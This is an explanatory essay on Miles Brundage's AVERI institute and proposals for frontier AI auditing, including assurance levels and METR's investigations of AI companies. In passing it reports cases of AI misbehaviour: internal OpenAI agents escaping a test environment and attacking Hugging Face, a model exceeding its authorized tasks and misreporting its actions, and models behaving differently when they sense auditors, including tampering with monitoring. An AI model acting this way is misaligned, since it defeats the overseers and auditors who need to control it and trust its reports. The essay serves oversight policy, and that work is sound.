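In his parting message, Brundage told colleagues that decisions about using AI inside the company would become increasingly important. *OpenAI Exec* (McKay, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own AI broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that concentrates on making its public releases safe can still be unprepared for what a model does before release.

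At the end of September OpenAI canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version, which had been planned for the following month. Ray (2026) reported that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within its authorized tasks, and the other whether it reported its actions properly. The cancellation is good evidence of the kind of safety culture Brundage had asked for, but also evidence that OpenAI could not reliably make a new model behave as well as the old one.

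Days later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned. Brundage had thanked him in 2024 for comments on the farewell post. Robinson was far blunter about the company, writing in The Atlantic that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that this no longer worked as AI became more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he thought his former colleagues were smart and well-meaning but rushed from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

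The world's readiness has improved less than Brundage wanted. His end-of-2025 deadline passed without comprehensive federal regulation. By then, the Trump administration had dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which he had wanted Congress to fund generously. But in 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed body early access to their models for review, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

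The companies have changed their position too. OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, but Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed the company to seeking mandatory national safety requirements and wrote that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone. Clark reported that about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the idea. Brundage was evidently right that his claim would not be controversial among OpenAI's leaders.

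OpenAI, at least, was still not ready in 2026 by Brundage's definition, since it could not keep its own AI securely contained. It is less clear whether the company is on track, because its precautions and its models' abilities have both grown. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a program, begun in November, in which OpenAI lets four outside groups, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, work on site to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If these groups can publish what they find, the public will no longer have to rely on OpenAI and its former employees to judge how ready the company is.

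## What is his plan for auditing AI companies, and how has it fared?

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage co-founded AVERI to pursue the outside auditing that he and his co-authors had recommended in 2020. He launched the institute publicly in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that wants to make auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal." It studies how audits should work and promotes policies that would encourage them. It plans to run some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a commercial auditor.

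Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million at launch toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work. The donors include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston and an insurer called the AI Underwriting Company. Current and former employees of leading AI companies, none of them executives, also donated.

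Brundage left OpenAI partly to be more independent, so these ties deserve some scrutiny. The insurer writes standards for AI companies and would benefit if audits to check compliance became common. Two of its staff also co-wrote AVERI's main paper. Donors who work at AI companies may own shares in the businesses AVERI wants audited, although Brundage told Kahn that these donors want more accountability. Five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered AVERI free use of their models.

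Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding, though one donor could still provide 49%. In financial auditing, a client that pays 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. But AVERI doesn't sell audits, so no company can reward a favorable audit with more business. The ties matter more for its work on standards, because its donors and the companies offering free access all have a stake in how strict those standards are. AVERI staff have already helped write AEF-1, a first set of rules for AI evaluators on matters such as access and conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one.

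### Why audit the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan in detail, though its 48 authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. As in the 2020 proposal, auditors would get secure access to private information. They would check a company's practices as well as its claims. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of models or data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

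Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more about their safety work. But a full description of a model's safeguards would help people who want to defeat them, and some of the riskiest systems may never be released. Outsiders also need expertise to judge whether a test was good, and they can't easily find out whether a company left out bad results. An auditor can examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books.

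Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to judge the whole company, including its computing hardware, security and decision-making. Otherwise an auditor may judge a whole company's risk from one part of it, a mistake they call an abstraction error. Their approach is in line with Brundage's 2025 criticism of policy that focuses on individual models.

One such error is portfolio blindness. A company has many systems besides its best-known product, including research models and internal tools with broader permissions. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled but miss a much riskier system that only employees use. Even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would not have covered the internal agents that attacked Hugging Face.

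Another is configuration drift, in which the audited system changes after the audit. Suppose an auditor finds that a model is safe when it can only write text, and a week later the company lets it run programs and loosens a filter. The model is the same, but the finding may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit results to expire when the conditions behind them change. They suggest yearly or twice-yearly reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change at any moment.

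### Four levels of assurance

No audit can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. A high grade doesn't mean that a company is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Expected date, as of January 2026 |
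|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Deeper technical access, samples of logs, computing records, and interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; staff not following policy | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
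| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The inner workings of all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, including the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Entirely new ways of cheating; sabotaged chips | Possibly late 2027 |

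The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Suppose a company says it tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons and found nothing worrying. An AAL-1 auditor would run some tests of its own but mostly accept the company's account of how it works. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, and would check records and interview staff to see whether the decision to launch the model depended on the results. An AAL-3 auditor would also look for other, more dangerous models that the company hadn't mentioned. An AAL-4 auditor would assume the company might be forging its records, and would inspect the chips themselves.

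Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They intend AAL-4 for very high-stakes situations, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels would cost several million dollars a year by the same estimate.

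The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon, and some of the necessary technology is immature. For example, an auditor who wants to rule out a secret training run must account for nearly all of a company's computing power. One possible tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. Such proofs still need too much computing power for practical use at scale.

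### Private auditors, public oversight

Brundage and colleagues want private organizations, for-profit or nonprofit, to carry out most audits. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. They also worry about giving any one institution too much power over AI, and a government that already writes and enforces the rules would gain more power if it did all the auditing too.

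Brundage and his colleagues acknowledge that private auditors have often failed. Accountants missed or tolerated huge frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Boeing's 737 MAX disasters showed the danger of letting a manufacturer do too much of its own safety certification. Brundage and his colleagues therefore want a public check on the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that the US created after the Enron scandal to set standards for financial auditors and inspect their work. An equivalent for AI could repeat audits to check their conclusions and revoke the credentials of auditors who did poor work. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members so that no one country controlled it.

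This is a sensible division of labor, but the body with legal powers doesn't exist yet, and Brundage and colleagues accept that creating it may take time. Until it exists, they are counting on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies to confirm that it was happening. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, reports that Amodei offered evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic would be able to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable.

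The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the embedded evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how the company divides its computing power.

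This looks a lot like what Brundage had been asking for, but that doesn't show that AVERI caused it. METR was reviewing Anthropic's safety claims before AVERI launched. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Three METR staff members also co-wrote the AVERI paper, so the two organizations probably influenced each other.

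### How METR's investigations compare

METR did several investigations in 2026 that give some idea of how auditing might work. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In November, METR published a much deeper study of Anthropic. The comparison below with the AAL criteria is informal and is not a grade from METR or AVERI.

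The November study meets the AAL-2 criterion for time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. METR's access was also close to AAL-2. It interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

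The scope was much narrower than that of AAL-2, which covers a company's safety practices broadly. METR mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding matters for safety, but it is little help in judging whether, for example, thieves could steal the models.

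METR's freedom to publish is harder to grade. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

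Brundage and colleagues would allow much of this. They want a company's board, and sometimes regulators, to see an auditor's full report, and the public to see at least a summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. They would send disputes over redactions to arbitration, whereas Anthropic had the right under METR's terms to redact any non-public information.

The study was therefore close to an AAL-2 audit of one question. It still led to a public disagreement that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

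An earlier review shows why deeper access may lead to more redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. In November, METR had stronger publishing rights but had also seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

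The Hugging Face investigation fits the scale less well. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described six days of work at OpenAI's premises. That is shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, but the investigators examined the behavior and reasoning of internal agents, which a standard test of a public product would not cover. Redwood Research, where one of the three investigators works, said that confirming OpenAI's own report on the attack was out of scope. Because checking a company's claims is central to an audit, the work was closer to an accident investigation.

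### Objections

Critics doubt that auditors can stay independent of the companies they audit, partly because an auditor who wants repeat business has a motive to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would ban payments that depend on the result, require waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. They admit that these rules aren't enough when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and needs the companies' permission for access.

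Auditors' friendships with company staff may be harder to regulate than their financial ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it difficult to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." But Chiodo also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. More useful access therefore brings auditors closer to the staff, and waiting periods don't solve this problem. For the higher levels, Brundage and colleagues propose using several audit teams and having an outside body inspect their work, which would help more.

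Chiodo and Edwards were just as skeptical of Amodei's terms on redaction. Edwards expected decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. Ajeya Cotra argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own opinions and tell good evaluators from bad ones. She took part in METR's Hugging Face investigation but was giving a personal view. Under Brundage's plan, the public would mostly rely on the auditor's conclusion and on the body overseeing the auditor. Without such a body, Cotra's case is stronger, though METR's November study shows how hard it is to publish the evidence.

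Auditors are also scarce. Few people know both AI and auditing, and AI companies can usually pay them more. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine people from accounting, cybersecurity, safety nonprofits and universities. He and his co-authors also suggest training academics and protecting careful auditors from lawsuits, since an auditor might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, which would make large audits very hard to staff.

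AI models may also behave differently when tested. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the person. Newer ones no longer do, according to Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, so even an auditor who can read a model's reasoning may miss the change in behavior.

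Brundage and colleagues recommend realistic tests, checks that the tested system is the one in use, and secure environments that keep a company from seeing the questions. These measures work better against a company that trains its model to pass the tests than against a model that recognizes an auditor. In January 2026 they thought it would be at least a few months before AI could carry out very sophisticated schemes to undermine audits. Even if that estimate is right, auditors may need better methods now.

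### Whether anyone has to act on an audit

An accurate audit could still change nothing. Brundage and his colleagues worry about companies treating audits as a box-ticking exercise, and say that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong reasons for companies to meet them. Cotra thinks the field doesn't have these yet. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Vague claims are a serious problem for audits that only compare a company with its own promises, but less so for Brundage's full plan, in which auditors also evaluate a company's practices against regulations and industry best practices.

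The law doesn't yet put much pressure on AI companies to be audited. Kahn writes that the EU's AI Act does not explicitly require audits of how AI companies test their models. The accompanying code of practice asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access, and some people read the rules as implying a need for auditors. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover some of the same risks as the proposed audits. But Brundage and colleagues wrote that existing regulations generally require a company only to have some kind of safety policy, and contain few standards for what the policy must achieve.

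Most outside scrutiny in the US therefore still depends on companies' consent. Platformer described OpenAI's decision to let in the Hugging Face investigators as voluntary. In November, Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health care and defense. That would give companies a commercial reason to take part without a law covering the whole industry. It wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to governments, so he and his colleagues also discuss requiring audits of every company above a certain threshold, but they don't say what it should be.
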